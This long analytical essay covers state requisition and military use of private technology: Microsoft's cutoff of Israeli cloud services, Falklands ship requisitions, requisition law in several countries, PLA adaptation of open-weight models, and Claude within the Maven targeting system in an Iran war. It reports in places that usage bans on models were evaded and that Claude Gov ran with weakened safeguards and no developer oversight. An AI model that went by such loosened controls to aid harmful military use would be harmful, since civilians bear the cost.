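On August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry, including certain cloud storage and AI services.

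The cutoff came 50 days after the Guardian's report and almost two years after the war began. It did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel or its other contracts with the military. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) records that human rights groups asked Microsoft, in a letter published that October, to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by Israeli government bodies.

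Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent and does not have "visibility into their workloads". If the transfer went ahead under Nimbus, the recordings are now with a supplier whose contract forbids it to cut off service as Microsoft did. Microsoft's refusal had the same weakness as Qwest's in 2001, because in each case the agency had another supplier. It may still have delayed Unit 8200 and cost it money, since moving thousands of terabytes and rebuilding custom software take a lot of work.

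In May 2026, the digital rights group EFF noted reports that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli subsidiary, and joined other organizations in asking the company to publish its findings in full. Microsoft instead released a short final account in June, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September 2025 and that the ministry still buys software, professional services, cloud storage and AI, including translation. It repeated the reports of a planned move to a competitor but did not confirm that the move had happened.

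Microsoft also promised stricter review before it signs national security contracts, and periodic checks on how its policies apply as circumstances change. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* mentions conflict zones as one focus of these checks. Employees can now anonymously report concerns about how the company's technology is used. The Decoder criticized the summary for leaving out the staff departures in Israel and pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the data.

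### What a cloud supplier can know

Microsoft never looked at the recordings. Smith said the company does not open customers' files in this kind of investigation and had relied on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Such records can show which unit bought a service, how much it used and in which country it stored the data, but not whether a file contains a phone call, whose call it was, or what an officer did after hearing it.

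Cloud suppliers sometimes choose not to inspect their customers' data, and for good reason. A hospital or a foreign ministry would be foolish to rent servers from a company that read its files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But a supplier cannot inspect an air-gapped system from outside, even if it wants to. Anthropic later had a similar problem when the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks.

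Usage records can still be revealing to someone who knows what to look for. Microsoft's second investigation found support for the Guardian's report in the company's business records, whereas the first had found no evidence of harm. The two reviews covered somewhat different questions, but Microsoft also had a specific allegation to check in the second. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain.

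Some people inside a supplier may also know more than its head office. An intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what Unit 8200 was storing, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". They knew that it was audio and that the unit had run out of space. Employees with security clearances may be legally unable to pass on what they learn. Google agreed to set up a team of cleared Israeli employees to receive information that Israel would not allow them to share with the rest of the company. Microsoft has promised to look more closely at how it manages clearances in some countries.

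A supplier could enforce limits without reading a customer's files by basing them on things it can observe. It could refuse to serve a particular unit, cap the amount of audio a customer may transcribe, or leave some AI tools out of a military contract. Microsoft did something similar when it disabled specific subscriptions. Such limits are crude, since a cap on transcription would also hamper a search for hostages. They also work only if the contract lets the supplier impose them. Google's consultants recommended one such limit before Nimbus began, when the company could still have declined to bid.

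## Requisition and mobilization law in Europe and China

Google and Amazon could have declined to bid for Israel's cloud contract, but an owner cannot refuse when a state requisitions property. The state usually pays the owner. Britain requisitioned merchant ships in the spring of 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on April 2. The islands lie 8,000 miles from Britain, and the navy had too few ships to carry the troops, fuel and ammunition that far.

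### Taking up merchant ships for the Falklands

British defense officials first met to plan on March 31, two days before the invasion of the Falklands, according to Chadwick's *Merchant Ship 'Conversion' in Warfare*. They expected to rely on the royal prerogative, old powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name without a vote in Parliament. English kings had used it to take ships since at least 1189. The task force commander's despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1982), dates the requisition order to the evening of April 4. Ministers announced it in Parliament the next day. The order allowed them to take any British ship, and anything on board, anywhere in the world.

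The cruise liner Canberra was in the Mediterranean, near the end of a three-month world cruise with 1,650 passengers. P&O Heritage's *South to the Falklands* says workers at Southampton turned her into a troopship in 48 hours, while Papers Past's *Civilians sailing to war*, a newspaper report from that April, says 60. The workers fitted two helicopter flight decks. She sailed on April 9 carrying two Royal Marine commando units and a parachute battalion, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Falklands conflict oral history SS Canberra*. That was five days after the order and a week after the invasion.

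| Ship | Civilian use | Requisitioned | Conversion | Military role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Cruise liner | Announced April 5 | 48 to 60 hours; sailed April 9 | Troopship |
| Uganda | Educational cruise ship | By mid-April | Three days in dock from April 16 | Hospital ship |
| Atlantic Conveyor | Container ship | April 14 | Sailed April 25 | Carrying aircraft and stores |
| Queen Elizabeth 2 | Ocean liner | May 3 | May 4 to 12 | Troopship |

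The work went quickly partly because the ships kept doing much the same job. A liner already had cabins, kitchens and a crew who knew how to feed thousands of people. The commander wrote that he could not have mounted the operation without the wholehearted cooperation of the owners, masters and crews. The order covered ships and their contents but not people, and the crews generally volunteered. Sally Goodman, a junior assistant purser due to join the Canberra for her next cruise, was given the choice and agreed to go. Once aboard, civilians came under naval discipline.

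The owners had good reason to cooperate. A minister's answer to Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 June 1982 vol 26 c168W* (1982), set out the terms. A 1939 law entitled owners to the cost of repairing any damage, the full value of a ship that sank, and a hire rate that included some profit. The government also offered to cover profits they lost for up to six months after the requisition ended, and it was reviving a tribunal to settle disputes. By April 29 it had requisitioned 16 ships and chartered another 12 under ordinary commercial contracts, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 29 April 1982 vol 22 c311W* (1982).

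The prime minister told Parliament that the defense secretary had three times overridden local and national peacetime safety limits on moving munitions through the port of Southampton (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 October 1982 vol 29 c257W*, 1982). The laws on explosives already allowed him to do this, so he could waive the limits for particular shipments and leave them in place for everyone else.

### The Uganda and the Atlantic Conveyor

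The Uganda dropped her passengers at Naples and entered a dry dock at Gibraltar on April 16. Hundreds of dockyard workers cut through decks, rerouted pipes and installed a 40-ton helicopter deck, according to the Royal Naval Association's *16 April Carrier Battle Group reaches Ascension Island*. The government formally declared her a hospital ship and said it had requisitioned her solely for that purpose (Hansard's *HC Deb 21 April 1982 vol 22 c111W* (1982)).

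Under the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, an enemy may not attack or capture a hospital ship. In return, the ship must treat the wounded of both sides, do only medical work and let the enemy inspect it. It may not send messages in secret code, which was a handicap in the Falklands War. The fleet could not warn a hospital ship's staff in plain language that casualties were coming without revealing its own position, so the staff could not prepare for them.

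Britain also suggested a neutral area at sea north of the islands, about twenty nautical miles across, where hospital ships could wait and exchange patients. Argentina accepted without a written agreement, and the area became known as the Red Cross Box. The convention does not provide for such a zone, but the ICRC's *Argentina/United Kingdom, The Red Cross Box* describes it as fully in keeping with the convention's spirit. The Uganda treated more than 700 British and Argentine patients in four months (Royal Museums Greenwich's *Cruise ship floating hospital SS Uganda during Falklands conflict*).

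This safeguard held, probably because both sides gained from it and could check on each other. Argentina had hospital ships and wounded men of its own. The rule also applied to the whole ship for as long as it served, so nobody had to decide whether a particular voyage counted as medical. Britain gave up little by obeying the rule, since it could send its troops on the Canberra. This arrangement would be hard to copy for AI because an enemy cannot see whether a model on a military server is summarizing patient notes or listing targets, whereas it could see the red crosses on the Uganda's hull.

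The Atlantic Conveyor, which carried helicopters, stores and the materials for a forward airstrip, had no such protection. On May 25 two Argentine Exocet missiles hit her and set her on fire, killing three naval ratings and nine merchant seamen, including her master, Captain Ian North. The claims for her loss exceeded the £5.25 million in the government's war risks fund, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 June 1982 vol 431 cc1117-8* (1982), and ministers had to ask Parliament for more money.

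The Atlantic Conveyor had no weapons and no launchers for chaff, the metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. Brooks, who had served on her as an officer, writes in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (2022) that there was no time to fit them. The Times' *Legal fears left Atlantic Conveyor defenceless* (2007) used declassified papers to give a different explanation, that government lawyers feared it was illegal to arm a commercial vessel. Both may be true, since officials had only eleven days between requisition and sailing to resolve a legal doubt.

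The lawyers' worry had some basis. A 1907 treaty, Hague Convention VII, sets conditions for turning a merchant ship into a warship, which include a commissioned naval commander, a warship's markings and an entry in the official list of warships. Chadwick shows that Britain met only some of these conditions for most of the ships. Those ships therefore had no clear right to fight, although carrying troops and supplies made them lawful targets. She concludes that this exposed them to unnecessary risk.

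Poor integration with the fleet may also have contributed. The Atlantic Conveyor was supposed to turn her strong stern toward any incoming missile, but she had no military radar and relied on the flagship, HMS Hermes, to tell her which way to turn. The order she received exposed her side instead. Brooks suspects that the message was garbled and that "turn 40 degrees to port" became "steer a course of 040". This is his own reconstruction, based on witnesses, ships' logs and the official inquiry. He adds that a correct turn might have left the missiles heading for Hermes, which had thousands of people aboard.

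### British powers since 1982

The prerogative still covers ships, but it is less clear how far it extends to other private property and whether owners have a right to be paid. In 1964 the House of Lords ruled that the government owed compensation to Burmah Oil, whose installations the army had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese. The next year Parliament passed the War Damage Act, which retroactively removed the right to such compensation. In 2008 the US Congress similarly passed a retroactive law to block customers' claims against the telephone companies.

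A UK minister who wanted to take an AI company's servers would probably use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act allows regulations that requisition or confiscate property in an emergency, which can include war, with or without compensation. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. They may not force anyone into military service or ban strikes, so engineers could still collectively refuse to work on a requisitioned system.

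In June 2025 the government's Strategic Defence Review proposed a Defence Readiness Bill, which would give ministers reserve powers to mobilize industry and military reservists as a crisis worsened. Ministers could use such powers before an emergency was severe enough to justify regulations under the 2004 act. The effect on AI companies would depend largely on whether the powers covered software services as well as factories and goods.

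### French requisition law

France rewrote its requisition law on August 1, 2023. The old rules dated largely from 1877 and 1938 and still gave troops a right to heating and lighting in private homes. Dupont (2024), in *L'indispensable réforme des réquisitions du Code de la défense*, explains that the reform dropped the division between military and civilian requisitions. The rules now depend on the kind of threat and how serious it is.

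The Council of Ministers, which the president chairs, holds the wider power. It can authorize requisitions by decree when there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the nation, the population, the territory or the institutions of the state. A threat that triggers France's defense commitments to other countries also qualifies, so an attack on an ally could be enough.

The second power belongs to the prime minister alone, who may order a requisition by decree in an urgent case if the interests of national defense justify it, even if nothing threatens the life of the nation. Legislators gave the example of recovering a military aircraft that had crashed into the sea when the state could not get the recovery equipment in time by other means.

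Both powers extend to any person, company, good or service. The government could therefore requisition computers, models and engineers' work from the French AI company Mistral. The American Defense Production Act, by contrast, excludes employment contracts. Under space rules issued in 2022, the French state can also requisition satellite services or take temporary control of a satellite. If Starlink had been a French company operating under these rules, France could have ordered coverage near Crimea without its owner's consent.

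A decree of October 2024 added limits. Officials must normally seek an agreement first, and a requisition must be strictly proportionate and limited in time. The state pays for all damage that results directly and certainly from the requisition, unless the owner caused it. An AI company could easily claim for computing time it could not sell, but it would be much harder to prove that a foreign customer had left because the army was using its model.

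The proportionality rule also gives a company an argument against an order to retrain its model to remove refusals. If the army can do its work with the existing model, such an order goes further than necessary. The argument fails if the refusals block that work, and the law has no exception for a supplier's usage policy. The company would then have to rely on other rights, such as those in its contract or the constitution.

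French governments have rarely used the general power. Dupont lists five decrees between 1961 and 2022, including two for evacuating French citizens during the 1991 Gulf crisis and one for helicopters to fight forest fires in 2022. The government requisitioned Air France's services in January 1991, but the airline flew very few flights under that order and did most of its work in the region under charter. Much like the threat of the Defense Production Act, requisition in France has mostly been a fallback for the state if negotiations fail.

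The newest French measures apply before a crisis. Since 2023 the state had been able to order licensed arms makers to keep minimum stocks of materials and parts. The *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) removes the license requirement and adds equipment for logistics, digital services, energy and health care. It also lets the state order companies it has designated as vitally important to hold up to six months' supply of whatever they need to keep operating. A company that ignores a formal warning faces a fine of €150,000. Unlike owners of requisitioned property, companies ordered to hold stock get no compensation for its cost. A cloud provider designated as vitally important might have to buy spare servers at its own expense.

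The government's bill for the 2026 law also proposed a "state of national security alert". The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on legislation, noted that this state would let authorities depart from some ordinary rules. A draft before the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 18 mai 2026* (2026) would have required operators, during an alert, to immediately report any incident that threatened the continuity of their operations.

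### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates AI mainly through its AI Act of 2024. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. The act's preamble justifies it on the grounds that national security is each member state's responsibility and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

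Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, for example, counts as high-risk under the act. The rules for such systems cover risk management, training data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. If an army takes the software from a civilian hospital and uses it only for wounded soldiers, those rules stop applying to the army's use, without any decree or declaration of emergency. The manufacturer must still follow them for the version it sells to hospitals. If the army later lends its copy to a relief mission for civilians, the act applies again, and whoever runs the mission must make sure the system complies.

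On the scale used for the other cases, the act's protection narrows automatically once the use becomes exclusively military. But a converted system may keep some of its civilian quality, because the army in the example receives software that the manufacturer has already tested and documented for hospitals, and it can keep that documentation. The danger comes from changes made after conversion, because no European regulator would check a version retrained on battlefield injuries.

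The boundary between national security and ordinary policing causes more difficulty, because the AI Act covers law enforcement and public security but not national security. A government therefore has an incentive to describe a surveillance system as a national security system. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state ordering telephone companies to hand over data cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. That ruling is harder to apply to the AI Act, which excludes national security uses regardless of who carries them out. A court could still ask whether the purpose was genuinely national security, and privacy law could protect the data the system used.

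Police who need a system urgently can use a separate exception in Article 46. It lets a national regulator allow a high-risk system into service before its formal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The regulator must first conclude that the system meets the act's substantive requirements, and the permission lasts only while the assessment continues. In an emergency, police or civil protection authorities may start using the system first and apply for permission during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. The telephone companies' customers got no remedy this strong after 2001, but discarding the results does not undo an arrest already made because of them.

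### Mobilization and intelligence law in China

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, requires citizens and organizations, including companies, to help prepare for mobilization in peacetime and to carry out the tasks they receive once it begins. Companies assigned to military production must be able to switch to it or expand it, and important projects and products connected with defense must meet military requirements from the start.

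In 2015, for example, China approved technical standards to make five types of new civilian ship, including container ships, suitable for military use. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has since used civilian ferries in landing exercises. Britain, by contrast, had to modify liners after the Falklands invasion had already happened, and sent the Atlantic Conveyor south without the defenses it needed.

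The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides on full or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires immediate action, the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, may take the necessary measures before the committee decides, reporting to it as they act. A 2020 revision of the separate National Defense Law added threats to China's "development interests" as grounds for mobilization. That phrase could plausibly cover an economic blockade or a cutoff of advanced chips.

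The law's tenth chapter allows the state to requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other supplies once mobilization begins, if its reserves cannot meet the need in time. Military units specify what they want, and local governments requisition it and issue receipts. Organizations and individuals must accept requisition. The state must return the property after use, restore anything it has altered, and compensate owners for losses and direct economic damage. Homes and household goods are exempt.

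These rules suit trucks and buildings better than AI. An army can return a data center to its owner, but returning a model's weights means little because the army can keep a copy. China's mobilization law also lets the state assign men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to defense support work during mobilization, with exemptions for some occupations and circumstances. A Chinese engineer would therefore find it much harder than an American one to resign in protest.

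Local authorities must also survey what their area could contribute in a war. Since late 2022, provinces and cities have set up national defense mobilization offices to manage such work, and military commentators in China have called for the surveys to include data, computing power and AI specialists. The PLA would learn from such a survey which companies have spare processors or useful datasets. The commentators' articles are evidence that some officers want these resources surveyed, but much weaker evidence that the surveys already cover them.

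China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even without a mobilization. Article 7 obliges organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Other articles let intelligence agencies demand cooperation and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Chinese officials and companies such as Huawei have denied that the law compels firms to spy abroad. Many Western governments read Article 7 as an open-ended duty, and a company that disagreed would have no independent court to appeal to. A Chinese company probably has less room to refuse than Qwest had in 2001, and its customers are less likely to find out.

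China may seldom need to compel companies to supply its military with AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the Chinese military's contract notices and reported in 2025 that many of its AI suppliers were private companies without a long history of defense work. These companies competed for the contracts, much as American companies do for Pentagon contracts.

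### Open-weight models in Chinese military research

An army can copy an open-weight model's published weights to an isolated military network and retrain them there, so it does not need to requisition or buy the model. The license may prohibit military use, but the developer cannot see a violation on that network. Even if it learned of one, it could only sue, which would be a poor remedy against a foreign army.

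Chinese researchers have already adapted Llama, a model made by Meta, the American owner of Facebook, for military use. In November 2024 Reuters described a paper from that June in which six researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, retrained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to answer military questions. They reported that the resulting model, ChatBIT, outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Reuters also found a paper in which researchers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to work on strategies for airborne jamming.

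Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorized. It also played down ChatBIT, saying that about 100,000 military dialogue records were a tiny amount of training data. So little data may limit the model's quality, but it can be enough to adapt a model's style and subject matter. Within days, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama. They were probably the only military users who would have obeyed the ban, which researchers linked to the PLA had already evaded.

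ChatBIT is evidence of research but not of field use. The paper did not report whether the PLA had put the model into service, and ChatBIT's base model is very old by current standards.

The evidence about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is somewhat stronger. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek, while one mentioned Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The procurement notices and Norinco's presentation are evidence only of an intent to buy or sell, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built.

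DeepSeek also dropped its own ban on military use when it released R1. The license for its earlier models, including the first release of V3 in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, a standard software license that sets no such limit for any user. No public evidence suggests that the PLA asked for the change, and many developers choose the MIT license because it is simple and familiar.

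The better evidence of actual use comes from medicine. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a hospital run by the PLA's Central Theater Command had installed a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 on its own servers to suggest treatment plans to doctors. DeepSeek had made its published 70-billion-parameter version by retraining Llama, an American model whose terms prohibited military use, so the hospital was probably running a model derived from Llama.

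## Claude in American targeting during the Iran war

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so the American military could get the model only through the company, whereas the Chinese military can download DeepSeek's models. Anthropic and the American military spent more than a year on approvals and integration. By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Claude was already part of the software that American officers used to find and rank targets, and it was in use from the start of the war. The American government also chose the date of the attack, so the case provides little evidence of how fast a government caught by surprise could put a civilian model to military use.

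### From first use to a $200 million contract

Most of this chronology comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, where no other leading AI company had yet deployed a model.

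The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In June the government approved Claude for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. In July the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

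This preparation made the Pentagon dependent on one supplier. Claude had provided all of the Maven Smart System's language-model functions up to the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that he could not simply turn on other models because integrating them with classified systems takes a lot of work. The day before the war, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

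### The protections on Claude Gov

Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The government version only partly kept these protections.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model more reliable and teaches it to decline some requests | Also comes from Anthropic, but produces fewer refusals on classified material |
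| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | The full list of prohibited uses | A shorter list, which still bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

A government might want a separate version of Claude because the commercial one can refuse its prompts. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

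By January 2026 the Pentagon's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had agreed, in peacetime, to relax its own restrictions. The District Court called the two remaining bans "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it no longer has access to it. The company cannot read the prompts, see the risk scores, or change or shut down a model in use. It can only supply a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

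If an officer broke the policy, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak, a contractor or the Pentagon itself. It could then sue or decline to supply the next version. Anthropic could not cut off Claude during a battle, as SpaceX could cut off Starlink over Kherson. This protected American commanders from a sudden cutoff, but it also made the two bans depend on the Pentagon's willingness to obey them.

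### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, because its drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir took over and the program continued, as the NSA's had after Qwest refused to take part. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, had more than 20,000 users by May 2025.

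CSIS describes how a target moves through the system:

1. Maven gathers satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. A person checks the label.
4. An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them, and the officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
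5. The officer orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result.

Before Maven, officers moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with Maven used about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

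Adding a language model lets an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, get summaries of uploaded documents, and request possible courses of action. The model can also look for patterns in thousands of detections that the vision software has made over time. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The agency helped run Maven, and no published test supports either number.

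Accounts of what Claude did in Iran vary. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to The New York Times (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) cautioned against treating Claude as the center of the operation, since it is one part of a larger system.

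The accounts are compatible if vision models and databases supplied most of the candidate targets and Claude helped officers search, summarize and compare what was known about them. Such help is still part of targeting. It resembles the work translation software did for Israeli intelligence, except that Claude could also suggest what to do next.

### The first day of the war

*Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS puts the figure at more than 1,000 and calls it ten times what was possible before Maven.

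Software alone cannot explain that increase, because the number of strikes also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are within range. Maven also may not have proposed all 1,000 targets. The Decoder, citing the Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Officers had probably prepared many of the others before the war.

The pace then fell. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven could also read damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes.

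Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said on March 11 that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. If that was accurate, the campaign stayed within Anthropic's usage policy, which banned weapons that kill without human control but allowed software that advises a person. The ban did not restrict what the Pentagon mainly wanted from Claude in the war.

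How well human review protects civilians depends on how much time reviewers have. If a cell of 20 people, the size of the one in the Army exercises, had to review 1,000 targets in a day, they could give each target about 14 minutes of work, assuming they worked 12-hour shifts and did nothing else. A cell of 2,000 could give each one 24 hours. Central Command presumably had far more than 20 people on the task, but replacing staff with software removes reviewers as well as clerks. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply accept the machine's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

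### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28 two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, while Iranian state media put it at 182. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

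The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite pictures taken years before the attack showed that it had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings, and that walls separated it from the base. Some intelligence analysts noticed the change, but it never reached the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) drew this account from Bloomberg's interviews with officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation.

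By March 11, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault for the missile strike on an Iranian school, and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In early reports, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources.

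Later reports gave commanders and software a larger role. In July, sources told CNN that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed rechecking. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings to avoid delaying the lists at the start of the war (Consortium News, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*, 2026).

In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report. People involved in the Pentagon's review said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm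 did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed their team's role.

That month the UN mission concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not verified it well enough. The mission considered this worse than negligence, because American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. It found no evidence of military use of the school. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but an attack can be reckless without being deliberate. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed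 war crimes in Iran* (2026).

The story about a commander differs from the press accounts of an outdated label. Both could be true if the database's listing of the site as a base made a report about the commander seem more credible. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by October 23, though investigators had submitted theirs to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further investigation. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections.

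### How much AI contributed

The claims that humans were to blame and that AI contributed can both be true. People failed to correct an error that was in the database before anyone connected a language model to Maven. The software then repeated the error as a recommendation, and officers in a hurry accepted it. Without Maven they might still have struck the school, because a wrong entry in a target database misleads human planners too. But a slower process would have given someone more time to act on the warnings or look at a recent satellite picture.

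None of these accounts says that Claude picked the school. They name Maven, and a list of known military sites can be compiled without a language model. General David Petraeus, a retired commander of American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He had no part in the investigation, but nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts him.

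The error was also different from the kind people usually measure, because Maven had the right building but the wrong description of it. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Those figures are too old to describe the system used in Iran, and better recognition alone would not have saved the school.

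The same problem affects legal review. The Brennan Center mentions reports that the military used AI to evaluate whether strikes in Iran were legal. Language models answered questions on the law of war well in *ARMOR 2025*, but a model given false information that a building houses the Revolutionary Guard may apply the law correctly and still wrongly conclude that the building is a lawful target.

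Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson and want more automation. Software could compare every proposed target with public maps and send any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder. That seems sensible, since software can check 1,000 addresses without fatigue and would only have had to flag the school for a second look. But it would help only if commanders waited for the answer, and by CNN's account, they already had a warning in Minab and went ahead.

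The safeguard that failed most clearly was therefore an institution's procedure. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidents of this kind. On the scale used in the other cases, the government narrowed this safeguard by weakening the office's work before the war, and commanders then evaded what was left by not checking old intelligence. Anthropic's contract could not have prevented this, because it did not cover a strike that a person had approved.

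### Iranian strikes on commercial data centers

In the first days of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks cut power, started fires and disrupted banking and other online services. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Iranian media close to the state described the Bahrain strike as a response to the centers' support for the American military.

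Whether such an attack is lawful depends first on whether the building is a military objective. Under Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the building must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but most governments and lawyers regard this definition as binding on every state.

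A data center that runs targeting software for an army at war probably meets the first condition, even if a private company owns it and most of its customers are retailers, but a data center does not meet it merely because its owner has military contracts elsewhere. The United States interprets the condition more broadly than most countries and also counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. An enemy could use that interpretation to justify attacking American cloud companies, whose taxes and services support the American economy.

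The second condition is harder to meet for a cloud service than for a factory. If the army can move its software to another region within minutes, destroying one building may gain the attacker almost nothing. The attacker would have a better case if the building held the only copy of some data, or if the army needed computers close to the front.

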